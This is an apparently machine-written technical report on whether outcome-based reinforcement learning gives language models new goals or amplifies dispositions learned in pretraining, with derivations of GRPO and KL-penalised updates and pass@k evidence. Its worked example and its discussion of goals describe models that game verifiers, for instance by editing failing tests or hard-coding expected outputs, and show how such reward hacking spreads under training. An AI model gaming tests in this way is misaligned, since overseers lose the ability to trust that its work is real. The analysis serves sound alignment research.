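# Whether outcome-based reinforcement learning gives language models new dispositions or brings out those learned in pretraining

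## The two stages of training and the question about goals

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents that write software or search the web with little supervision. Developers train the models in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large body of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers adjust the network so that it follows instructions and solves problems. A growing part of post-training is outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times and training makes the attempts with a correct final result more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training techniques, although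 larger pretraining runs still help.

Pretraining trains a model to imitate what people wrote, while outcome-based reinforcement learning reinforces whatever reaches the right result, whether or not a person would have done it that way. It is therefore an open question whether the later stage gives a model strategies and aims of its own or only makes some of the imitated ones more frequent.

### What prediction teaches

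A base model is the network that pretraining produces, before any further training. It defines a probability distribution over the next token given all the tokens before it, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). During pretraining, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a passage, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, so that the token that actually came next receives more probability. To generate text, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the passage and repeats.

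Base models make poor assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continued a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Each fragment looks like something from a web page. The model had learned how such pages continue, and most do not stop after answering a question.

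Predicting text well nevertheless requires considerable understanding. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page containing the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. A network can continue that page correctly only if it has learned some procedure for long multiplication. The paper's example about people is a short story written by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda hopes that David, a former colleague, will recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he has been pursuing the same job for months. He gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, the network has to represent what each character knows and wants.

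Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a network will predict text better if it infers the author's beliefs and aims. People form intentions based on their beliefs and desires, and write to carry out those intentions. The training data contains only the words, but the opening of a document gives evidence about the author's beliefs and aims, which constrain the rest of the text.

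Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of propositions, A, some believed a different set, B, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 short documents had one author, who was not identified. Most of the documents that a small network produced after training on them were internally consistent: 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author, and 36% only an author who believed both sets. A linear classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial internal state to the average for A documents, the network produced A propositions 89% of the time.

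Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues in which a network learned to predict 82 million Amazon product reviews without seeing the star ratings. The value of one neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was labelled favourable or unfavourable. Holding that neuron at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

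These were small networks, and Andreas claims only that language models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of an author's state of mind. The toy network as a whole also had no consistent view of its world. It could continue as an A author or a B author, depending on the text so far. Similarly, a base model as a whole has no consistent set of aims. It has learned to reproduce many characters, or personas, along with their aims, and these include patient teachers, careful engineers and swindlers. An aim that a model pursues because it learned to reproduce agents who have it is an imitation-learned goal.

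### Training on outcomes

Outcome-based reinforcement learning repeats a loop described in *ReSyn* (2026). The model generates several candidate solutions to a question, a verifier returns 1 for each correct solution and 0 for each incorrect one, and a weight update makes the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. When the verifier is a program, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

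In the multiplication example, the prompt is to compute 347 × 28, and the model produces eight rollouts, each a complete attempt with its reasoning and a final number. Three of them end in 9,716, which is correct. The first computes 347 × 20 and 347 × 8 and adds the results. The second computes 347 × 30 and subtracts 347 × 2. The third uses the same method as the first but makes two errors that cancel, writing 6,930 for 6,940 and 2,786 for 2,776. The verifier compares only the final number with the answer key, so all three score 1. The update raises the probability of the tokens in those three rollouts, including the faulty steps, and lowers it for the tokens in the other five.

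Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, define an outcome-level reward as zero at every token until the end, when the whole response receives one score. That score does not distinguish a sound step from a lucky one. It also does not depend on whether the working was courteous, honest or recognisable to a mathematician, unless the developer adds another term to the reward. *ReSyn* notes that some developers add a small reward for following a required format.

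Two other kinds of post-training draw more directly on human examples or preferences. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies finished solutions and the network learns to predict them token by token, much as in pretraining but on a chosen set of examples. For 347 × 28, a person or another model has to write out the working. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its prediction replaces the verifier's score. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, writes that fine-tuning on examples teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgment against a program.

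*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that training on ratings requires estimating what people want from noisy comparisons, whereas a verifier is usually reliable but may seldom have anything to reward. If all eight rollouts are wrong, the loop has no success to make more likely. This dependence on the model's own successes is the main reason to suspect that outcome-based training works with what the model has already learned. But the reward doesn't depend on how the model reaches its answer, which is the main reason to suspect that training could produce something new.

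### Capability, disposition and goal

A model might write a working exploit (code that uses a flaw in a program to break into it) when a company's security team asks it to test the company's own server, but decline when an anonymous user asks it to target someone else's. The working exploit shows a capability, which is the ability to do something. The refusals, if they hold across many phrasings and settings, show a disposition, which is a stable tendency to act in a certain way. Training might change either one without changing the other. For example, more training in programming might improve the exploits but leave the refusals as they were.

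Researchers often use "propensity" for what this report calls a disposition. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of one coding model, distinguishes the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them, including power-seeking and lapses in honesty.

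A goal is more specific than a disposition. Marks and colleagues describe agency, roughly, as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. Andreas describes a desire as a ranking of possible futures, which can be identified inside a system because it does not depend on what the system has observed but does help predict what the system will do. The same good behaviour can come from different goals. For example, two models could refuse the anonymous user in identical words, one because it aims to keep other people's computers secure and the other because it aims for a high score from a grader that penalises exploits. Their refusals would match as long as the grader was in place, but might differ if the models had evidence that no grader was present, or if a fault in the grader rewarded an intrusion.

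Test scores also reflect both ability and propensity. Base models have seen both good and bad code, and Marks and colleagues observe that a base model able to write good code often writes something worse, because worse code is the more probable continuation. On a benchmark, that tendency would look like a lack of skill. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensities such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in task performance. A higher score after reinforcement learning could therefore mean that the model gained a new ability or that it became more likely to use one it already had.

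### Elicitation, composition and creation

Researchers disagree about which of these happens. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes one camp that thinks RLVR amplifies abilities the base model already has, and another that finds new, composite capabilities after training. Part of the disagreement comes from loosely defined terms.

Elicitation means increasing how often a model produces a behaviour that the starting model already produces at a practical rate. If a base model gets a kind of multiplication right once in fifty attempts and the trained model gets it right forty-nine times in fifty, that large gain is still elicitation. Creation means enabling a model to produce a behaviour that the starting model could not produce within any practical number of attempts.

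The word "practical" is needed because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero. On a strict reading, nearly any proof or program would already be "in" the base model, and creation would be impossible by definition. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, instead use "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Some behaviours appear under ordinary sampling, and some rarer ones appear when a researcher draws many samples. Others require a chain of improbable intermediate steps that ordinary sampling does not reliably complete. The boundary of accessible support depends on the model, the sampling method, the evaluation and the computing budget, so a claim of creation means little unless its author states them.

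Li and Liu also reject equating supervised fine-tuning with elicitation and reinforcement learning with creation. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model can teach a weaker model behaviours it would never have produced. Reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only change the probabilities of behaviours the model could already produce.

Composition means joining skills the model already has into a procedure it did not produce before, so it is not clearly either elicitation or creation. Suppose a calculation has ten steps, and the base model gets each one right one time in ten, independently. It will get all ten right once in ten billion attempts, too rarely to observe in practice. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will complete the whole calculation about 60% of the time. A researcher might call this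 elicitation if they measured success on each step, but creation if they measured success on the whole calculation. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues for a similar account, in which RLVR improves sub-tasks the model can already solve and so assembles chains of reasoning that were absent from the base model.

These terms need more care when applied to dispositions. Given a suitable opening, a base model will continue in the voice of almost any character, so it can sometimes show almost any human disposition. Knowing that training only brought out a disposition is therefore little help in judging whether that disposition is welcome.

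### Why goals depend on the answer

The best-known hopeful argument in this area predates the wide use of outcome-based training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, considered systems that wrap a language model in a program with a memory file. The file holds ordinary sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires and plans, and the program uses the language model to work out what to do based on them. In a simulated town they describe, an agent named Sam Moore starts the day with the goal of running in a local election and spends it talking to neighbours about his candidacy.

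They argued that such agents ease three familiar difficulties. Developers of older reinforcement-learning agents had to express a goal as a mathematical reward, and often got it wrong. One robot, rewarded for the height of the underside of a red Lego brick, flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. A language agent can take the instruction in English. Older agents also confused means with ends. For example, one that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys it had no use for, whereas a language model can work out that spare keys are useless. Finally, people can read a language agent's aims and plans because they are written as sentences in a file.

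Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini gave illustrative numbers for the benefit. They started with Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence, which multiplies a series of conditional probabilities to get about 10%. When they greatly reduced the probabilities that language agents affect, the product fell to 0.05%. With more modest reductions, it fell to 1.9%. They advised investing in language agents rather than reinforcement-learning agents.

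They considered whether the language model inside the agent might develop goals of its own and slip them into its plans. They were less worried about this because, they argued, the model has no information that its outputs steer an agent, and its weights do not change while the agent operates. Outcome-based reinforcement learning weakens both replies. It changes the weights before the agent starts operating, so the model could already have a goal by then. Developers also now use this training on agent tasks, where the model's outputs drive actions from the start (Verma's book describes training a small search agent this way, including its tool calls). A language model that has been through such training and then runs inside a language agent belongs to both of the groups that the 2023 argument treated as alternatives. The memory file may still contain the sentence "organise a party", but the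 argument works only if the model interprets that sentence and acts on it more or less as a person would.

Reinforcement learning can certainly produce goal-directed behaviour with no human model to copy. Marks and colleagues point to the networks that began from random weights and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing a single human game. Language models begin from a rich stock of imitated agents, and much of the present optimism about their goals rests, openly or not, on an inference from that fact:

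1. Pretraining supplies human-like goals.
2. Reinforcement learning only elicits what pretraining supplied.
3. What training only elicits keeps its goals.

Marks and colleagues hold a qualified version of the view that human-like goals persist through reinforcement learning. They expect a character from pretraining to account more fully for a model's behaviour when the model learns less during reinforcement learning, but they add that this reason may weaken as developers scale up that training.

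The claim about elicitation can be false while the claim about persistence is true, and vice versa. Training might create a method of proof that no base model could have reached, and the model might go on using it for its users' purposes. Elicitation would then be false as a general account, but the model's goals would be unchanged. Now suppose a base model occasionally edits a failing test instead of fixing the program. A verifier that only runs the tests gives those rollouts full reward, so the habit spreads. Training has created no new behavior, but the aim the model most often displays has changed from working software to passing tests. A small change can be enough for such a shift. In Andreas's encyclopedia, a single adjustment to the starting state made one kind of author dominant without teaching the network any new proposition. Even if the base model could reach every ability of the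 trained model, researchers would still need to find out which of the base model's many aims training had made dominant.

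## How rewarding correct answers changes a model's probabilities

Outcome-based training adjusts a model's weights by a rule simple enough to work through by hand. The rule explains why many researchers expect this training to amplify what the model learned in pretraining, and how a model's most common aim could change without any new aim appearing. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the attempts it might make at a given problem.

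### One update

An update aims to raise the expected reward, which is the average score over all possible attempts, weighted by how likely the model is to make each one. If p(y) is the probability of an attempt y and r(y) is its score, the expected reward is the sum of p(y) × r(y). No program can list every attempt, but calculus provides a way round this. The gradient of p(y) is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely, and it equals p(y) times the gradient of log p(y). The gradient of the expected reward is therefore

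the average, over attempts drawn from the model, of r(y) × ∇ log p(y).

A program can estimate this average from a few attempts. For each attempt, it computes the direction to move the weights that would make that attempt more likely, then moves them that way in proportion to the score. Methods that do this are called policy-gradient methods. The simplest is REINFORCE, which *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes as the basis of PPO and GRPO, the two most familiar methods for language models.

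*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several rollouts for the same problem and subtracts their mean reward from each rollout's reward. The difference is the rollout's advantage. In the earlier example of 347 × 28, three of the eight rollouts ended in the right number, so the mean is 0.375. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one has −0.375. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same advantage applies to every token, including those in the two arithmetic errors that cancelled out.

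Subtracting the mean leaves the average direction of the update unchanged but makes individual updates less noisy. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the model, which GRPO doesn't need. But GRPO needs many attempts per problem, because it calculates each attempt's advantage relative to the rest of the group. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per problem.

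The original version also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculated the resulting advantages when the reward is simply right or wrong. If a fraction s of the attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of √((1−s)/s) and each failure gets −√(s/(1−s)), so a success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. With one success in eight, the success gets 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With seven successes in eight, each success gets 0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. Some developers leave out this division, as in *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a training run for science and mathematics problems.

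If all eight attempts fail, the mean reward is zero, every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance that a group of eight contains a success is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%, so about 124 in every 125 groups leave the weights unchanged. A group of 64 raises the chance to about 6%.

Groups in which every attempt succeeds are equally uninformative. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, discards both kinds and keeps sampling until the batch holds only groups with both correct and incorrect attempts. Adding this step raised the trained model's score on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. The filter makes better use of the model's existing successes, but it cannot produce a correct answer to a problem the model always fails.

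### The best policy when drift has a price

Many versions of this training also charge the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Here the reference is the base model. Let p₀ be its distribution and q the new one. The charge is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(q(y)/p₀(y)) over attempts drawn from the new model. Training then maximises

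Σ q(y) × [r(y) − β log(q(y)/p₀(y))].

The best q has an exact formula, and the proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) is short. Define a distribution

q*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(q*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels p₀ and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ q*).

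The first term does not depend on q. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore q*, which gives each attempt a new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the base model here as a prior and the reward as evidence. A large β makes the evidence weak, so the update is small. With a right-or-wrong reward, the update multiplies the odds of a correct attempt against a wrong one by exp(1/β). As β approaches zero, this factor grows without limit and the probability of a wrong attempt falls to zero. The result is the base model conditioned on success, the same distribution you would get by sampling from the base model and discarding the failures. Korbak and colleagues give the example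 of a ban on swearing, where the probability of texts with swear words drops to zero and all other texts keep their relative probabilities.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two attempts with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the base model, whatever the value of β. If the base model writes one valid proof fifteen times as often as another, so does the ideal trained model.

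This result is the mathematical basis for the view that reinforcement learning only brings out dispositions learned in pretraining. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on the safety of systems that predict text, uses it to describe fine-tuning as an update of the pretrained model on the reward. On that description, the trained model still draws on the text distribution it learned in pretraining but gives more weight to text that scores well.

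### Two motives behind a correct answer

Conditioning on success preserves the ratios among successful attempts, but it can change the ratios among dispositions. In an invented example, a base model attempts a programming problem, and the verifier marks an attempt correct if it passes a set of unit tests. Most attempts are task-directed, meaning that the model tries to write a working program. A few are grader-directed, meaning that it tries only to pass the tests, for instance by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Training multiplies the weight of every correct attempt by 100, which corresponds to β = 1/ln 100, or about 0.217.

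| Kind of attempt | Share in base model | Share × weight | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-directed, correct | 6% | 600 | 67.3% |
| Grader-directed, correct | 2% | 200 | 22.4% |
| Task-directed, wrong | 90% | 90 | 10.1% |
| Grader-directed, wrong | 2% | 2 | 0.2% |

Success rises from 8% to about 90%. The ratio of task-directed to grader-directed attempts among correct attempts stays at 3 to 1, but grader-directed attempts rise from 4% of all attempts to about 23%.

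This happens because the two dispositions succeed at different rates. Half of the grader-directed attempts pass the tests, compared with one in sixteen of the task-directed ones. Passing is therefore evidence that an attempt was grader-directed, so conditioning the model on passing makes grader-directed attempts more probable. If a disposition succeeds at rate s, the reweighting multiplies its total weight by 1 + 99s. The factor is 50.5 for the grader-directed attempts and about 7.2 for the task-directed ones.

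Under the same formula, the share of grader-directed attempts would fall from 4% to about 0.6% if the tests were so thorough that these attempts never passed. On a harder problem, their share would rise. If only 0.5% of attempts were task-directed and correct, with the original grader-directed figures, the same training would make 58% of all attempts grader-directed. A weaker penalty would push that share towards 80%.

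This example counts directly against the premise that a model keeps its goals if training only elicits what it had already learned. The training is elicitation on any reasonable definition, since every kind of attempt appears at least about twice in a hundred samples from the base model, yet it changed what the model usually tries to do. A defender could instead claim only that training adds no aims the model didn't learn in pretraining. The example is compatible with this weaker premise, but the premise is not very reassuring, because the model learned the aims of swindlers as well as careful engineers in pretraining. The hopeful inference also requires that attempts with unwelcome aims do not pass verifiers more often than attempts with welcome ones.

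The labels in the table describe types of attempts, which aren't enough to identify a goal. A base model that games the tests 4% of the time might be imitating a few dishonest programmers, or ordinary programmers who sometimes cut corners. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the difference would affect how the trained model behaves on tasks that have no tests.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

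Developers often drop the penalty. *DAPO* does so because a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. *Aryabhata 2* does so because two H100 GPUs did not have enough memory to hold both the model and the reference copy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO needed the penalty when the reward was rare and came only at the end. Without it, GRPO got worse as training went on. But those networks started from scratch, so the penalty stabilised training by keeping each one near the recent version of itself that had generated the data, rather than near a pretrained model.

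Where developers keep a penalty, it may be very weak. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a commonly used β. At that value, if the base model gives two attempts equal probability, the one with 0.1 more reward becomes more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other in the ideal solution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also observes that, in practice, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance.

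Removing the penalty has a different effect from making it weak. For any β above zero, however small, the ideal policy keeps the 3 to 1 ratio among successes. At zero there is no single ideal policy, because a model that always writes a working program and a model that always games the tests both get full reward. Which policy the model ends up with then depends on its starting point and the path of training.

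Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive what that path looks like under idealised gradient ascent. For two outcomes i and j with advantages aᵢ and aⱼ,

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

When two outcomes have the same advantage, the more common one grows faster, which widens its lead and strengthens the effect. If we treat the four rows of the table as four single outcomes, the ratio of honest to grader-directed successes grows from 3:1 to about 25:1 by the time success reaches 90%. Grader-directed attempts then make up only about 5% of the total, compared with 23% under reweighting. On the harder problem, where grader-directed successes start out four times as common as honest ones, the same feedback widens their lead instead. The exact figures mean little for a real model, which spreads each kind of attempt over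 a huge number of token strings, but they suggest that it matters a great deal which route to success is more common early on.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a tendency in the other direction. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same new tasks, using language models and robot-control models. Among policies that solve a task, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts favoured those with a small KL divergence from the starting model, even though nothing in the objective required it. The closest policy that always succeeds is the starting model conditioned on success, which would keep the ratio at 3 to 1. But a policy can be closer than the fine-tuned one without being the closest, so I would not treat their result as evidence that real training preserves such ratios exactly.

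Chance also plays a part, because training samples answers in small groups. With the numbers in the table, a group of eight contains at least one success about 49% of the time, and exactly one about 36% of the time. In a quarter of those single-success groups, the success is grader-directed. It gets an advantage of 0.875, while the seven failures, most of them honest attempts, each get −0.125. Such accidents average out over very many groups, but a real run has a limited number, and the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe could preserve an early accident. A strategy that never appears in any group gets no direct reward, however good it is.

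The formula for q* treats each problem separately and doesn't cover prompts outside the training set. A real update changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, which is perhaps the largest difference between the ideal and practice. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier abilities, so training on one set of problems does affect others. Through these shared weights, practice on arithmetic might help with algebra, and a habit of satisfying tests might spread to work that has no tests. The equations don't determine how far such a habit would spread, so the question of dispositions needs measurements.

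Training also runs for many rounds, and each new policy generates the attempts for the next round. Mroueh analysed an ideal version of GRPO with a fixed reference model. If the success rate starts above zero, it converges under mild conditions to a higher value. In every round, the policy's probabilities are still the reference model's multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward, so the 3 to 1 ratio stays the same however many rounds are run. But dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes their effect much stronger. With β at 0.217 and an 8% success rate, the first round multiplies the odds of success by more than 20 million, compared with 100 without the division.

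Some developers also change the reference model during training. The algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* resets it to the latest model at the start of each round. Two rounds that each multiply the odds of success by 100, with a reset between them, have the same effect as one round that multiplies them by 10,000. A strong penalty in every round therefore does not guarantee that the final model stays near the base model.

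Huang and colleagues recommend resets because many small steps can reach a good policy that one penalised step could not. They also prove that training without resets can fail, using a constructed case in which the base model needs no more than about six attempts, on average, to find the best answer. REINFORCE then makes that answer exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A penalty for leaving the base model does not prevent this, because any penalty weak enough to allow improvement also allows the collapse. On a single problem, the collapse requires an inferior answer that earns partial credit, as a half-working program might. If the reward is strictly right-or-wrong, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer, so it cannot rise while that probability falls.

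Once every attempt at a problem passes, every advantage is zero, so training on that problem no longer pushes the model to change. *DAPO* reports that the share of such problems grew during training. If a quarter of the passing attempts are gaming the tests at that point, further training on the problem does nothing to reduce that fraction.

### Free energy and the line between elicitation and creation

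Li and Liu, whose notion of accessible support the previous section introduced, base their distinction between elicitation and creation on the same penalised objective, which they rewrite in the language of physics. Free energy in physics is energy minus temperature times entropy, and a system held at a fixed temperature settles where its free energy is lowest. Li and Liu define the energy of an attempt as its reward with the sign reversed. They minimise

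average energy + β × KL(q ‖ p₀).

This is the earlier objective with its sign flipped, so it has the same solution. The coefficient β acts as the temperature. When β is low, probability concentrates on the attempts with the lowest energy.

Supervised fine-tuning fits the same scheme. An attempt has low energy if it is more common among the demonstrations than in the base model. In this scheme, both kinds of training reweight the base model, but they differ in where the energy comes from. If the demonstrations include an attempt that has zero probability under the base model, the energy becomes infinite and the description no longer applies.

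The scheme also explains why elicitation can look like a sudden discovery. For two attempts a and b,

log(q*(a)/q*(b)) = log(p₀(a)/p₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

A rare attempt becomes more likely than a common one when its extra reward is large enough to make up for its lower probability in the base model. At β = 0.217, one extra point of reward is enough if the base model produces the common attempt up to 100 times as often as the rare one. A small change in β shifts this limit, which can make a behaviour that was just outside it dominant and produce a large jump in a benchmark score.

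Li and Liu describe accessible support as a landscape. Behaviours that appear under ordinary sampling lie in basins, rarer ones lie in tails, and those that need a chain of unlikely steps lie behind barriers. Others have no probability at all. Training that strengthens a basin or a tail is elicitation. Creation begins with the behaviours behind barriers, and in their view reaching these requires changing how the model generates attempts, for example through a search that keeps several partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that bring in new information.

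Theoretical work supports the view that outcome rewards struggle to teach a model answers it almost never gives. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns and each prompt has one correct answer. If the base model gives that answer a probability α, the number of attempts the verifier must score grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. When the base model does no better than guessing, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer, so outcome rewards may need exponentially many attempts. For example, a guess at a 20-token answer, with ten choices for each token, has one chance in 10²⁰ of being correct. If the verifier checks each token as it arrives, the amount of checking needed grows only in proportion to the answer's length. In the paper's simulations, when the correct answer started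 with a probability near zero, that probability stayed there under outcome rewards and rose under step-by-step rewards.

The line is harder to draw for an actual model, because the equation has a sharp boundary only at a base probability of exactly zero, which almost never occurs. In practice, the boundary therefore falls between tails and barriers and moves with the sampling budget, and Li and Liu accept that accessible support has no unique estimator. For example, a behaviour with a success rate of one in a thousand has a 0.8% chance of appearing in 8 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024, and is nearly certain to appear in 10,000. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k with budgets such as 128 and 1,024, and they note that with an astronomically large budget even random tokens would produce a correct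 solution.

Training can sample a model many more times than an evaluator does. Each round of *DAPO* draws 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, or 8,192 attempts. A trick that works on many of those problems but occurs once in a million attempts would turn up about once every 120 rounds, and training could then reinforce it. A researcher who drew a thousand samples from the base model would almost certainly miss the trick and might conclude that training had created it. A fairer test would give the base model as many attempts at similar problems as training used. This would take a lot of compute, but the number of attempts would no longer be chosen for convenience.

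Even with a fixed budget, whether training counts as elicitation or creation depends on which model the result is compared with. In the earlier example, a base model completes a ten-step calculation once in ten billion attempts. Training on shorter problems could make the single steps reliable, after which the full calculation would appear in ordinary samples and later rounds could reinforce it. Each round would be elicitation compared with the model at the start of that round, but the whole run would be creation by Li and Liu's definition, because it made the calculation reachable for the first time compared with the base model.

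These difficulties don't arise for the grader-directed attempts in the table. They make up 4% of the base model's output, so a modest number of samples would include some, and their growth counts as elicitation wherever one draws the line between elicited and new behavior. How common they become depends on how often they pass the tests.

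## What repeated sampling shows about coverage

If outcome-based training only makes existing successes more frequent, the starting model should match the trained one when given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators draw n attempts, where n is at least k, count the correct ones, c, and compute

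1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no success. In the earlier example, three of eight attempts at 347 × 28 were correct. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight, and 10 of these pairs contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@2 is 18/28, or 0.64. Putting 3/8 into the first formula gives 0.61. That shortcut comes out too low on average, while the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value.

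The average of pass@k over a benchmark estimates the model's coverage, the share of problems it solves within k attempts. An invented benchmark of two problems shows how coverage can fall while accuracy rises:

| Model | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.96 |
| Trained | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

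After training, the model reliably solves the first problem but can no longer solve the second. It scores eight times as high as the base model with one attempt per problem, but the base model scores higher with 18 or more.

### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues found this crossing in real models. They compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RLVR. The tests covered six mathematics benchmarks, three coding benchmarks and two that combine mathematics with images. In mathematics, most of the trained models came from a public project that had applied GRPO to base models and rewarded only correct answers. In coding and image tasks, the starting models had already undergone some fine-tuning, so those comparisons are weaker evidence about pretraining.

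Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could usually write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. The evaluators sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens more strongly than the model's own probabilities do. They also used top-p 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, so no number of attempts could produce a solution that needed a discarded token.

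With one attempt, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them in all three areas. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Even trained models that began nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 eventually fell behind.

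Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, on which the base model had a pass@1 of 9.9% and a pass@256 of 67.2%. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On 821 held-out problems, most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. At step 150, the base model did not overtake every trained model on the held-out problems. Models trained with three of the six algorithms they compared matched or slightly exceeded its pass@256.

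The starting models solved nearly every problem that the trained models solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model did not solve.

Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's solutions were new by measuring their perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ)), where T is the number of tokens and P(yₜ) is the probability the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. Low perplexity means the text is predictable for that model. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range covered by the base model's responses, so they looked like text the base model tends to write.

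The perplexity test used only two problems, with 16 responses from each model. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can hide a rare step. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one step that the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability, that step raises the perplexity by about 1.4%, but the base model would still take it in only one attempt in a million. The subset result is therefore better evidence that the base model can reach these solutions in practice.

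Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every k. This comparison is a useful control because it shows that the measure can detect wider coverage when training adds it.

### Guessed answers and flawed reasoning

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that lucky answers inflate the base model's score at large k. It proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct.

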